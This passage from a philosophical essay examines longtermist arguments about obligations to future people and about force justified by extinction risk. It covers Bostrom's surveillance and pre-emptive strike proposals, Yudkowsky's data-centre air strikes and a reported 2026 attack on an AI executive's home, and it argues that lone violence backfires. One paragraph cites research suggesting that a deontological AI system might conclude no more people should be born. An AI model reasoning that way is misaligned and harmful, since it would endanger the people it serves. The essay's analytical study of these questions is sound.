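This isn't a proof, because permissibility isn't transitive either. I may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch to save someone's life at great risk to myself. I may also play video games all afternoon instead of taking that risk. But I may not break my promise in order to play video games. Mogensen claims only that anyone who thinks Hiroko must wait owes an explanation, and he rejects several possible explanations.

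One possible explanation appeals to what Hiroko would have to sacrifice. A passer-by needn't enter a burning building, but if he goes in and rescues one child, he shouldn't leave behind another he could save just as easily. Perhaps Hiroko likewise needn't have a child but must choose the better-off child if she has one. Mogensen responds by supposing that she would be equally happy with or without children. She would then lose nothing by remaining childless, but it still seems permissible for her to have the blind child when the alternative is no child.

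Another explanation is that waiting would produce a better outcome. But having a happy child may also produce a better outcome than having none, and few people think Hiroko has to have one.

Elizabeth Harman offers a third explanation. She argues that causing a child to be born blind harms the child, and that this is wrong when Hiroko could create similar benefits without the harm. Mogensen objects that a doctor who can save only one of two patients needn't choose the one who would recover with less pain. The comparison is imperfect. Both patients have a claim to be saved, so the doctor might toss a coin to be fair to them, whereas neither of Hiroko's possible children has a claim to be conceived. Still, it isn't easy to explain why that difference would oblige her to wait.

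A defender of the Stakes Principle could say that Hiroko's choice doesn't involve high stakes. Mogensen answers that if she may choose the worse option once, she may do so every time she faces the same choice, and may plan to. With enough repetitions, the difference in value between her two plans becomes as large as we like. This is the weakest step in his argument, because many permissible acts can add up to an impermissible plan, as Tenenbaum's example of the dog in the lift showed. Someone who believes that high stakes create obligations will probably say the same of Hiroko's plan.

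Mogensen has another reason to doubt that we must improve the far future. People tend to think Hiroko ought to wait if waiting would prevent a disability, but not if it would give her a child with exceptional abilities. Future people will probably be richer and healthier than we are, so improving the future will usually mean replacing people who would have been well off with others who would be even better off. He doubts that what counts as normal matters morally, but he admits that if it doesn't, we could revise either judgement, and might conclude that Hiroko should also wait for the gifted child.

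### Reasons that permit without requiring

Mogensen explains these judgements with a distinction from Joshua Gert. A reason has justifying strength if it can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, and requiring strength if it can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. The chance to save a life at great personal risk has a lot of justifying strength, since it can justify breaking a promise. It has much less requiring strength, since I am permitted to stay home and play video games instead.

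On what Mogensen calls the Non-Requiring View, the fact that an act would create a happy person has justifying strength in proportion to how good that person's life would be, but no requiring strength. A couple may therefore have a child even if this burdens them and their other children, but they don't have to. He adds that the prospect of creating a miserable life does have requiring strength, so it would be wrong to have a child who would only suffer. This doesn't oblige us to end the human race to prevent all future misery, because happy lives can justify letting humanity continue.

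If the Non-Requiring View is right, future lives don't oblige anyone to reduce the risk of extinction, let alone to kill for it. But the victim in our example also needs protection from someone who would kill her if it were merely permissible. On this view, $10^{16}$ happy lives have enormous justifying strength. Mogensen doesn't discuss killing, and he could say that a constraint limits what those lives can justify. Without such a limit, killing her might still be permissible on his view, though not required.

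A different version of the couple's case suggests a limit. Parents may have a fourth child even if the other three will get less of their attention, but they may not kill one of the three so that they can have ten more. Now suppose that killing one child would lead to the conception of 10,000 happy people. I doubt that many people would find this permissible, though some would allow killing one person to save 10,000 from death. Because the number is the same in both cases, scope insensitivity can't explain the difference. This is some evidence that creating lives doesn't count towards a threshold in the way that preventing deaths does.

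It is not conclusive, because extinction differs from having fewer people. Extinction would also end the shared human project that Bostrom mentions, but that loss doesn't grow in proportion to $N$.

### Chappell's defence of stakes sensitivity

Charlotte Unruh rejects the stakes-sensitivity principle for a broader reason, in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. She thinks our duty to help others is inherently limited. We ought to help often enough, but we may choose whom to help and how, even when the best option would require little sacrifice. On her view, saving resources for the future is one of many ways to do our share.

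Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity* that this gives us too much latitude. Suppose your finger is already on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to save a drowning person. It would be indecent to lift your finger without pressing it because your chosen cause is music. Pressing a different button that supports the arts instead might be permissible. But if the first button would prevent a genocide, you clearly ought to press that one, so the stakes affect how much latitude you have.

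He also thinks philosophers pay too much attention to duty. A good person who is deciding where to give money wants to know what she has most reason to do, not just the minimum she is required to do. If she has more moral reason to help the far future, it doesn't matter much whether we call this an obligation. This reply would also apply to Mogensen, who agrees that it would be better for Hiroko to wait.

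I find this convincing about the buttons and about charity, but less so about people who will never exist, since the people in Chappell's examples are alive and about to die. Chappell argues that the point extends further. We can refrain from creating a miserable person for her sake, even though she will then never exist, so we could likewise create a happy person for her own sake. Someone who accepts Mogensen's asymmetry will deny that the two cases are parallel, because a miserable person we created would have a complaint against us, whereas nobody would have one if we didn't create the happy person.

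A commenter raises Mogensen's other objection, that benefits may add up when we rank outcomes but not when we weigh reasons for acting. Chappell answers that it would be strange to think we ought to do something and also ought to hope we fail. Someone who rescues Jones but hopes the rescue fails, so that the viewers can enjoy their match, does seem confused. But someone who limits aggregation can avoid this by preferring that the rescue succeed, even if she agrees that the viewers would gain more in total.

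None of this permits killing for the sake of the future. Chappell stresses that the principle is compatible with outright absolutism. He also discusses the philosopher David Wiggins, who held that we have no reason of beneficence at all to commit an atrocity, even if the long-run results would be best. On that view, the benefits to future people don't have to be weighed against the victim's life. The principle is compatible with this view too, because it applies only when there are no serious constraints.

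### The paralysis argument

So far, we have counted future people only as possible beneficiaries. If we count the good that an act indirectly does them, perhaps we should also count the harm. In *The paralysis argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) argue that a deontologist who counted this harm would be forbidden to do almost anything.

Their example is a drive to the supermarket to buy milk. The driver delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them conceive different children as a result. Those children affect other people and have descendants of their own. Eventually, some people will die young who would otherwise have lived long lives, and others will live long lives who would otherwise have died young. The driver has no more reason to expect benefits than harms.

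A strict consequentialist can treat these unknown effects as cancelling out in expectation, though some philosophers doubt that she is entitled to. A deontologist who thinks harming is worse than failing to benefit has a bigger problem. Suppose the trip is expected to cause one early death and prevent another, and that she counts a death she causes as heavily as 1,000 deaths she prevents. The balance is then

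$$1 - 1{,}000 = -999$$

lives, and the milk can't make up for that. If she stays at home, people will still die young, but she will only have allowed their deaths. In the statement of the argument that *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) quotes, the conclusion is that "you should therefore try to do as little as possible".

Mogensen and MacAskill consider this absurd and intend it as a problem for deontologists. They think the most promising way out is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to benefit others, with a focus on the long term. Their reasoning is presumably that someone who works to improve the far future can expect to do more good than harm, unlike someone who buys milk.

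This may not be enough, because a longer human future also contains more harm. Suppose someone prevents extinction, and one in every 500 people who live as a result dies early from some consequence of her act. If she counts each of those deaths 1,000 times, the deaths outweigh the new lives two to one, even if she counts every new life as a full benefit. An asymmetry strong enough to cause paralysis could therefore make it wrong to save humanity.

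In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro argues that advanced AI systems governed by standard versions of deontology need not be especially safe, even though rules against harming people might seem to make them so. An asymmetry between harms and benefits could contribute to this. A powerful system that gave harms far more weight might conclude that it would be better if no more people were born.

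A deontologist would do better to question whether the driver has harmed anyone in the relevant sense. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) addresses the problem for people who accept the constraint. She defines it as the principle that harming someone is harder to justify than letting the same harm happen, other things being equal. A deontologist can reply that other things are not equal when a harm is a remote and unforeseeable result of buying milk.

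She needs to explain which remote harms still count. She can't exclude every harm that depends on other people's choices, because an arms dealer is partly responsible for what his customers do with the guns. A better test may be whether an act makes that kind of harm more likely. Selling guns to a militia makes murder more likely. Driving to the supermarket changes who will eventually be murdered, but as far as the driver can tell, it doesn't make murder more likely.

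Under this test, buying milk is permissible, but killing someone for a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction is still wrong, because the victim's death is certain. Carbon emissions are harder to classify. They count as harmful because they make deaths from floods and heat more likely, but they also help determine who will be alive to suffer the floods. A deontologist who wants to condemn emissions has to say that an act can wrong people who would otherwise never have existed.

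## Surveillance, air strikes and lone attacks: force defended by appeal to extinction

Some prominent writers on existential risk have argued that governments should be ready to bomb foreign laboratories or data centres, or should consider building the means to watch everybody all the time. None has proposed killing an innocent person for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving humanity. In April 2026, officials in San Francisco arrested a man for allegedly attacking the home of an AI executive, and found a document on him about humanity's "impending extinction".

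### A strike on a state that refuses to cooperate

The earliest of these proposals, in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), concerns a technology that still doesn't exist. Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a huge range of objects from simple chemicals and a set of instructions. In his scenario, tiny self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere are much easier to make than a defence against them. Most of the research is public, so other laboratories will soon have assemblers too, and eventually somebody will release the replicators.

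Bostrom thinks the only option is to stop assemblers from spreading until a defence is ready. Countries would agree to temporary limits on using assemblers and to thorough monitoring. They would first pressure any country that refused, and if that failed, they would threaten force and eventually use it. He thinks the need to save humanity would then outweigh the usual moral objection to attacking a sovereign state.

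He requires that doing nothing be highly likely to lead to catastrophe, and that the attackers use no more force than they need to reduce the threat to an acceptable level. They might also owe compensation to the people of the country, many of whom would bear little or no responsibility for their leaders' actions.

The argument in this passage is much closer to threshold deontology than to multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of future lives. A prohibition that normally holds gives way when the danger is extreme and probable, and the people harmed may still be owed something. A strict consequentialist would have trouble with the phrase "acceptable level". If extinction would mean the loss of $10^{16}$ lives, she has no reason to accept any threat that more force would reduce, unless the extra force creates dangers of its own.

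Bostrom discusses a pre-emptive strike on a sovereign nation, and some critics have accused him of promoting nuclear ones. He doesn't mention using nuclear weapons, though, and doing so would be hard to reconcile with his limit on force. He also claims, more debatably, that deciding to develop the technology without enough regulation is an act of aggression, because it puts the world at greater risk than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. That might make the leaders responsible legitimate targets, like a skier who means to start an avalanche, but it wouldn't make the laboratory's night guard one.

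### A camera round every neck

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that discovers it. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, so his argument also covers catastrophes short of extinction. He imagines, for example, a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials.

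If one person in a million wanted to cause mass destruction and nothing could deter them, there would be about 8,000 such people today. Bostrom considers several ways to protect civilisation from them and finds most inadequate. Even halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because a few attackers could still cause mass destruction. He concludes that a general solution would require police who can reliably stop individuals before they act, and global institutions that can make every state cooperate.

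To illustrate such policing, he describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone has to wear around the neck. Software analyses the recordings as they come in and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. He writes that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. With 7.7 billion people in 2019, the total comes to about $1.1 trillion, which was under 1 percent of GDP adjusted for price differences between countries and slightly over 1 percent at market exchange rates.

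Another extreme measure he mentions is locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 percent chance of trying to destroy a city. He predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The ratio follows from the cutoff, since 99 of every 100 people who only just meet it are innocent. If each plotter would otherwise kill a million people, the policy saves about 10,000 lives for each innocent prisoner, so someone who would kill one person to save 1,000 could hardly object to the numbers.

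Bostrom predicts this support without endorsing the policy, and he does not judge whether the case for surveillance and global governance outweighs the case against. For most of the paper he says almost nothing about the difficulties, on the grounds that readers already know them, but he does list some dangers. Despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, and a world government captured by a pernicious ideology might be impossible to replace.

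In an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Bostrom said that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The same article reports that, in a conversation with the head of TED, he suggested implementing freedom tags. The paper's position is between these two. Bostrom writes that his analysis gives an additional reason to develop these powers, and that in theory a single dominant superpower could impose them on everyone else. He also considers building the system early and leaving it mostly switched off, because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. He admits that even a dormant system could make oppression more likely.

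That admission is especially important for anyone who gives great weight to the far future. A permanent world dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's own definition, whereas a disaster that killed 15 percent of people probably wouldn't be. Suppose, with invented figures, that universal surveillance removed a 10 percent chance of such a disaster but added a 1 percent chance of a permanent tyranny that halved the value of the future. It would save

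$$0.1 \times 0.15 \times 8 \times 10^{9} = 120 \text{ million}$$

people alive today in expectation. But if the future would otherwise hold $10^{16}$ lives, the expected loss from tyranny would be equivalent to

$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times 10^{16} = 5 \times 10^{13}$$

lives. On these figures, the larger the future, the stronger the case against surveillance.

### Air strikes on data centres

Yudkowsky's proposal concerns a technology that companies are already developing. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky replied in TIME that the letter asked for far too little. He expects everyone on Earth to die if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people under anything like present conditions.

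He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with governments tracking every sale of the specialised chips such runs require. If a country outside the agreement were building a large cluster of these chips, he argued, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also argued that they should put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and be willing to run some risk of such an exchange.

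The article drew headlines such as Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Some readers concluded that Yudkowsky wanted to use nuclear weapons against countries that refused to join. He denied this in a note added two days after publication and said he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He meant that a coalition should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. Vice's headline is closer to his view than that reading, since he did rank extinction by AI as worse than nuclear war.

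In an earlier note he defended himself against the charge of advocating violence. He argued that laws and treaties always rest on force and that an honest writer should say so, but that lawful force differs importantly from unlawful force. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, also calls for an international ban that governments would be prepared to enforce.

A treaty normally binds only the countries that sign it. A commenter on a forum copy of the article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* says he knows of no treaty that permits force against a non-signatory that hasn't attacked anyone. Yudkowsky agrees that his proposal would be extraordinary but cites Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. The commenter thinks Israel was right to destroy the reactor but objects that the strike was unlawful, so it can't show that an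 attack on a data centre would be lawful. The United Nations Security Council could authorise such an attack, but only if none of its five permanent members vetoed it.

Intelligence about a hidden programme can also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because they wrongly believed it had weapons of mass destruction. A large data centre may be easier to detect than a weapons laboratory, but it is harder to tell from outside what its owners are training.

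### How much the air strike depends on future people

The original article hardly mentions future generations. Yudkowsky writes about the death of everyone on Earth, including children alive now, and describes his partner's grief that her daughter might not grow up. A later TIME profile reported that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 99 percent. At that probability, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is about 7.9 billion, so the argument does not need to count future people.

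To see when future people would make a difference, suppose that a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people and have a 1 percent chance of ending humanity. The table shows the highest chance of causing such a war that a strict consequentialist would accept to destroy a data centre, depending on how much the strike would lower the risk of extinction by AI. The figures are illustrative and ignore people killed by the strike itself.

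| Reduction in the risk of extinction by AI | Counting only people alive today | Counting $10^{16}$ future people too |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percentage points | 80 percent | Any chance |
| 10 percentage points | 16 percent | Any chance |
| 1 percentage point | 1.6 percent | Almost any chance |
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.16 percent | 10 percent |

For someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, counting future people hardly changes the verdict on a strike. But for someone who thinks a strike would reduce the risk by only one percentage point, counting them would justify it even if it would almost certainly start a nuclear war. Her tolerance for war would still have limits, because counting future people also makes it more important to avoid the small chance that the war itself would end humanity.

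If dozens of countries were training dangerous systems, bombing one data centre might do little to lower even a high risk of extinction. Yudkowsky has in mind a situation where a ban has stopped all the other data centres from training such systems, so the last one might account for most of the remaining danger.

The ban also has a downside. In a discussion of the article under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter puts the chance of catastrophe at about 1 percent and suggests that almost everyone would consider the proposal deranged at that level. Another replies that 1 percent of 8 billion people is still 80 million people. A third argues that a thirty-year ban would result in between 1.9 and 3.8 billion deaths if only advanced AI could stop people from dying of old age.

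On his lower figure of 1.9 billion, which is 24 percent of the 8 billion people alive today, someone who counted only those people should support the ban only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 24 percentage points. Someone who also counted $10^{16}$ future people would need a reduction of only about one in 5 million. Counting future people can therefore determine whether a moratorium is justified at all, even when it makes no difference to Yudkowsky himself. The third commenter's estimate depends on the very speculative assumption that advanced AI would arrive soon enough, and be good enough at medicine, to save nearly all those lives.

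### An attack on a private home

OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that on 10 April 2026 a man travelled from Texas to San Francisco and went to the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors allege that he threw an incendiary device at the house. Officials who arrested him found a document that expressed opposition to AI and AI company executives and discussed "our impending extinction". Nobody was hurt, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). Local prosecutors charged the man, who was 20, with attempted murder and attempted arson, and federal prosecutors added charges over the device and property damage.

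Yudkowsky responded in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that attacks by individuals could not prevent superhuman AI, even if someone ignored every moral objection. If one executive or researcher disappeared, another would take over the work, and if one company closed, the others would buy its chips. In his view, halting 5 percent of AI research would delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5 percent of humanity. He compares such attacks to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work however desperate the parent was.

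One commenter points out that this analogy probably wouldn't persuade a potential attacker, who thinks his target contributes to the danger, whereas puppies don't contribute to cancer. A strict consequentialist could also object that an act can be worthwhile without saving the world, because delaying everyone's death even slightly would have enormous value.

Yudkowsky's stronger argument is that violence damages the campaign for a ban. Suppose an attack somehow delayed extinction by a whole year. That would give 8 billion people an extra year each. But Bostrom's lowest estimate of the future is $10^{18}$ years of life. If an effective treaty would secure that future, the attack would do more harm than good if it lowered the chance of getting one by more than

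$$\frac{8 \times 10^{9}}{10^{18}} = 8 \times 10^{-9},$$

or about one in 125 million. An attack that frightened politicians and the public away from the cause would very probably do worse than that. In this case astronomical stakes count heavily against violence.

The evidence that violence backfires is reasonable but not conclusive. Yudkowsky says that nonviolent movements succeed more often, at least in countries with functioning police. Another commenter, who had reviewed the research on protests, was about 80 percent confident that violent protests don't work and 90 percent confident that peaceful ones do. Others replied that researchers may be reluctant to publish the opposite result and that successful revolutionaries tend to play down their own violence. But the revolutions they mention involved large armed movements, so they are poor evidence about what one man can achieve by attacking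 a house.

Yudkowsky says that the leaders of campaigns against superhuman AI were begging their supporters not to be violent. A commenter adds, from hearsay, that two activist groups, Stop AI and PauseAI, had already rejected the accused man because of his open interest in violence.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes the attack from the air strikes he proposed, on the grounds that the force behind a good law is predictable and people can avoid it by obeying the law. He wants Altman to face the same legal prohibition on building superhuman AI as everyone else and to have no other violence to fear. This distinction applies well to the owners of an illegal data centre, who could shut it down before anybody bombed it. It applies much less well to the people of a neighbouring city, who could obey every law and still be killed if the owners' government retaliated with nuclear weapons.

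### Who decides what to sacrifice

Critics of longtermism often worry more about who would use it than about its arithmetic. In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach ask how much people today should give up for speculative future benefits, and who decides who makes the sacrifices. They imagine governments devoting a quarter of all human resources to stopping asteroids, ordering universities to study them and taking over factories to build missiles.

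They also suspect that the philosophy suits powerful interests. A billionaire who has invested in a dangerous technology might fund thinkers who discuss the distant future, hoping to draw public attention away from the harm the technology does now. They quote Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of longtermism, who warns that attention to digital people in the far future could distract from the problems of actual human beings.

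This concern is hard to apply to Yudkowsky, whose ban would destroy the main business of the richest AI companies. It fits Bostrom's surveillance proposal much better. A government that wanted to monitor its opponents would have a reason to exaggerate the danger of a black ball, and most citizens would be unable to check its claims.

Greaves and MacAskill explicitly leave room in longtermism for constraints against serious harm, so Kaspersen and Wallach are too quick to call it a form of consequentialism. But a politician who invokes humanity's future may overlook those constraints.

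Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher who inspired much of effective altruism, shares this worry. He warned in a 2021 article that if we see everything in terms of existential risk, present problems can seem almost insignificant, and almost anything that improves humanity's chances can seem justified. He cited Lenin and Stalin, who used Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history to justify their crimes, but he didn't suggest that today's longtermists would condone atrocities.

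A defender of longtermism can reply that campaigners against slavery also appealed to a better future that they might never see. We learn little about how dangerous such appeals are in general by looking only at tyrants who made them. Singer's comparison is more useful as a warning about leaders who promise an enormous future benefit, demand severe harm now and let nobody question whether the harm will produce the benefit. Bostrom's 2002 proposal has the first two features, but it requires a high probability of catastrophe, which other governments could dispute.

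### Reasons to keep a rule that seems mistaken

Most longtermists who reject violence give practical reasons that a strict consequentialist could accept. Toby Ord warns in *The Precipice* that one person who acts without integrity could discredit the whole effort to protect humanity's future. MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* that naive calculations in favour of harmful acts are almost never correct in practice. He adds that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would have the best results, which is a moral constraint that a strict consequentialist would reject.

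Yudkowsky developed the practical argument in a series of essays in 2008. In "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", he argues that evolution gave people a tendency to sincerely believe that seizing power or breaking rules would benefit everyone when it would mainly benefit themselves. Someone who finds a brilliant argument for murder should therefore suspect her own mind before trusting it. In "Ethical Injunctions", he concludes that people should follow some rules even when breaking them seems right, because someone who thinks an exception is justified is much more likely to have made a mistake than to be right.

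The case for letting such rules lapse when the stakes are high enough depends on how mistaken killings affect humanity's survival. If a person who feels certain that a killing would save humanity is right only once in 10,000 times, multiplying $10^{16}$ lives by one in 10,000 still leaves a trillion, but this calculation assumes that the other 9,999 killings have no effect on humanity's survival.

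Suppose instead that a justified act of violence lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, while a mistaken one raises it by a thousandth of a percentage point, for example by provoking conflict or discrediting people who are working on safety. The expected change in risk is then

$$-\,0.0001 \times 0.01 + 0.9999 \times 0.00001 \approx +\,0.000009,$$

so violence makes extinction more likely by about nine in a million. That costs 72,000 lives in expectation if only people alive today count, and 90 billion if there are $10^{16}$ future people. Raising the stakes makes the rule more important, because mistaken violence endangers the same future that the agent is trying to protect.

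Confidence is a much greater threat to the rule. On these figures, someone should break it if she thinks she has more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and anyone who has convinced herself that violence is necessary will think her chances are far better than that. So the rule protects people only if she follows it without redoing the calculation each time. A strict consequentialist can have good reason to train herself to do this. But if she really knew that a killing would save humanity, then under her theory she still ought to break the rule.

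Yudkowsky doesn't treat every such rule as absolute either. In one of the 2008 essays, he discusses the Norwegian saboteurs who sank a ferry in 1944, killing eighteen people, because it was carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. He hopes never to face such a choice but says he can't condemn the saboteurs. They were fighting an occupying power in a war, and they had a clear target and good reason to think that sinking the ferry would destroy the heavy water. None of this is true of someone who attacks a house in the belief that it will stop AI.

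### When one mistaken person is enough

Even if each person usually judges well, a large group may contain somebody who misjudges. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when many well-meaning people could each carry out an act alone but disagree about how beneficial it would be. The person with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone, and that estimate is likely to be too high.

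Suppose 1,000 people each consider whether some act of violence would reduce the risk of extinction. It wouldn't, and each person has a 99 percent chance of seeing this. If they make their mistakes independently, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 99.996 \text{ percent}.$$

If they instead form 200 groups of five, and nobody acts unless at least three members of their group agree, the probability that any group goes ahead falls to about 0.2 percent. The benefit would be smaller if the members had all read the same essays and made the same mistakes, so it helps to consult people who disagree.

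The unilateralist's curse also affects governments. If nine nuclear powers each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a foreign laboratory had to be destroyed, there would be a 61 percent chance that at least one would attack it. If five had to agree, the chance of an attack would be less than 0.1 percent. This is a reason to prefer Yudkowsky's coalition to the single powerful nation that Bostrom was willing to allow in 2002. The coalition would also be more likely to deter other countries without using force.

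The same reasoning applies to building a dangerous technology. If ten companies could each build a system that would kill everyone, the most optimistic company would decide for the rest. Requiring agreement before anyone uses violence is therefore easier to defend if companies also need agreement before they take such risks. When they don't, people who fear extinction may feel that the rules protect only those who endanger them. That is a strong argument for regulation, but it doesn't make a lone attack any more likely to work.

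### Where the three views disagree

The three moral views agree about the attack on Altman's home, though for different reasons. They disagree much more about surveillance and air strikes.

| View | Universal surveillance and preventive detention | Air strike on a data centre that could end humanity | Attack by an individual on an AI executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict consequentialism | Permitted if the lives saved outweigh the risk of lasting tyranny | Permitted if it prevents more expected harm than retaliation would cause | Forbidden, because it would probably make things worse |
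| Threshold deontology | Surveillance may be permitted in an emergency; detention only if it saves enough people per innocent prisoner | Permitted if the danger is great and probable enough | Forbidden, because it wouldn't avert the disaster |
| Absolutism | Surveillance may be permitted; knowingly imprisoning the innocent is forbidden if that constraint is absolute | Forbidden if the attackers intend to kill innocent people | Forbidden if he is innocent, whatever the consequences |

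If harming the executive would be useless, an attacker can't avoid the threshold deontologist's verdict by claiming that the executive isn't innocent. Self-defence permits only force that is necessary to stop an attack, and harming this executive stops nothing if another would take over. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* comes close to making the attacker's claim when he says we should neither expect nor hope that sane people will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone.

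To judge the air strike, the threshold deontologist has to decide whose deaths to count. Suppose 100 innocent people work in the data centre and she requires 1,000 lives saved for each person killed. The strike must then save 100,000 people in expectation. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, it must lower the risk of extinction by at least one in 80,000. But suppose she also counts deaths from nuclear retaliation. Even a 1 percent chance of 5 billion deaths adds 50 million expected deaths, so the strike would have to save about 50 billion people, which is more than are alive. She can reply that the other government would be responsible for most of those deaths, and that the victims would probably die anyway if the AI destroyed humanity. Still, she can hardly ignore deaths that she expects her own act to provoke.

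Absolutism doesn't necessarily forbid the strike. Many absolutists, especially in the Catholic tradition, distinguish between intending someone's death and foreseeing it as a side effect. A pilot who bombs a data centre intends to destroy the machines, and he would succeed just as well if the building were empty. On this view, he may bomb it if the good at stake is great enough in proportion to the deaths he foresees. An absolutist who accepts this reasoning could permit an air strike that kills 100 technicians and still refuse to imprison one person she knows to be innocent.
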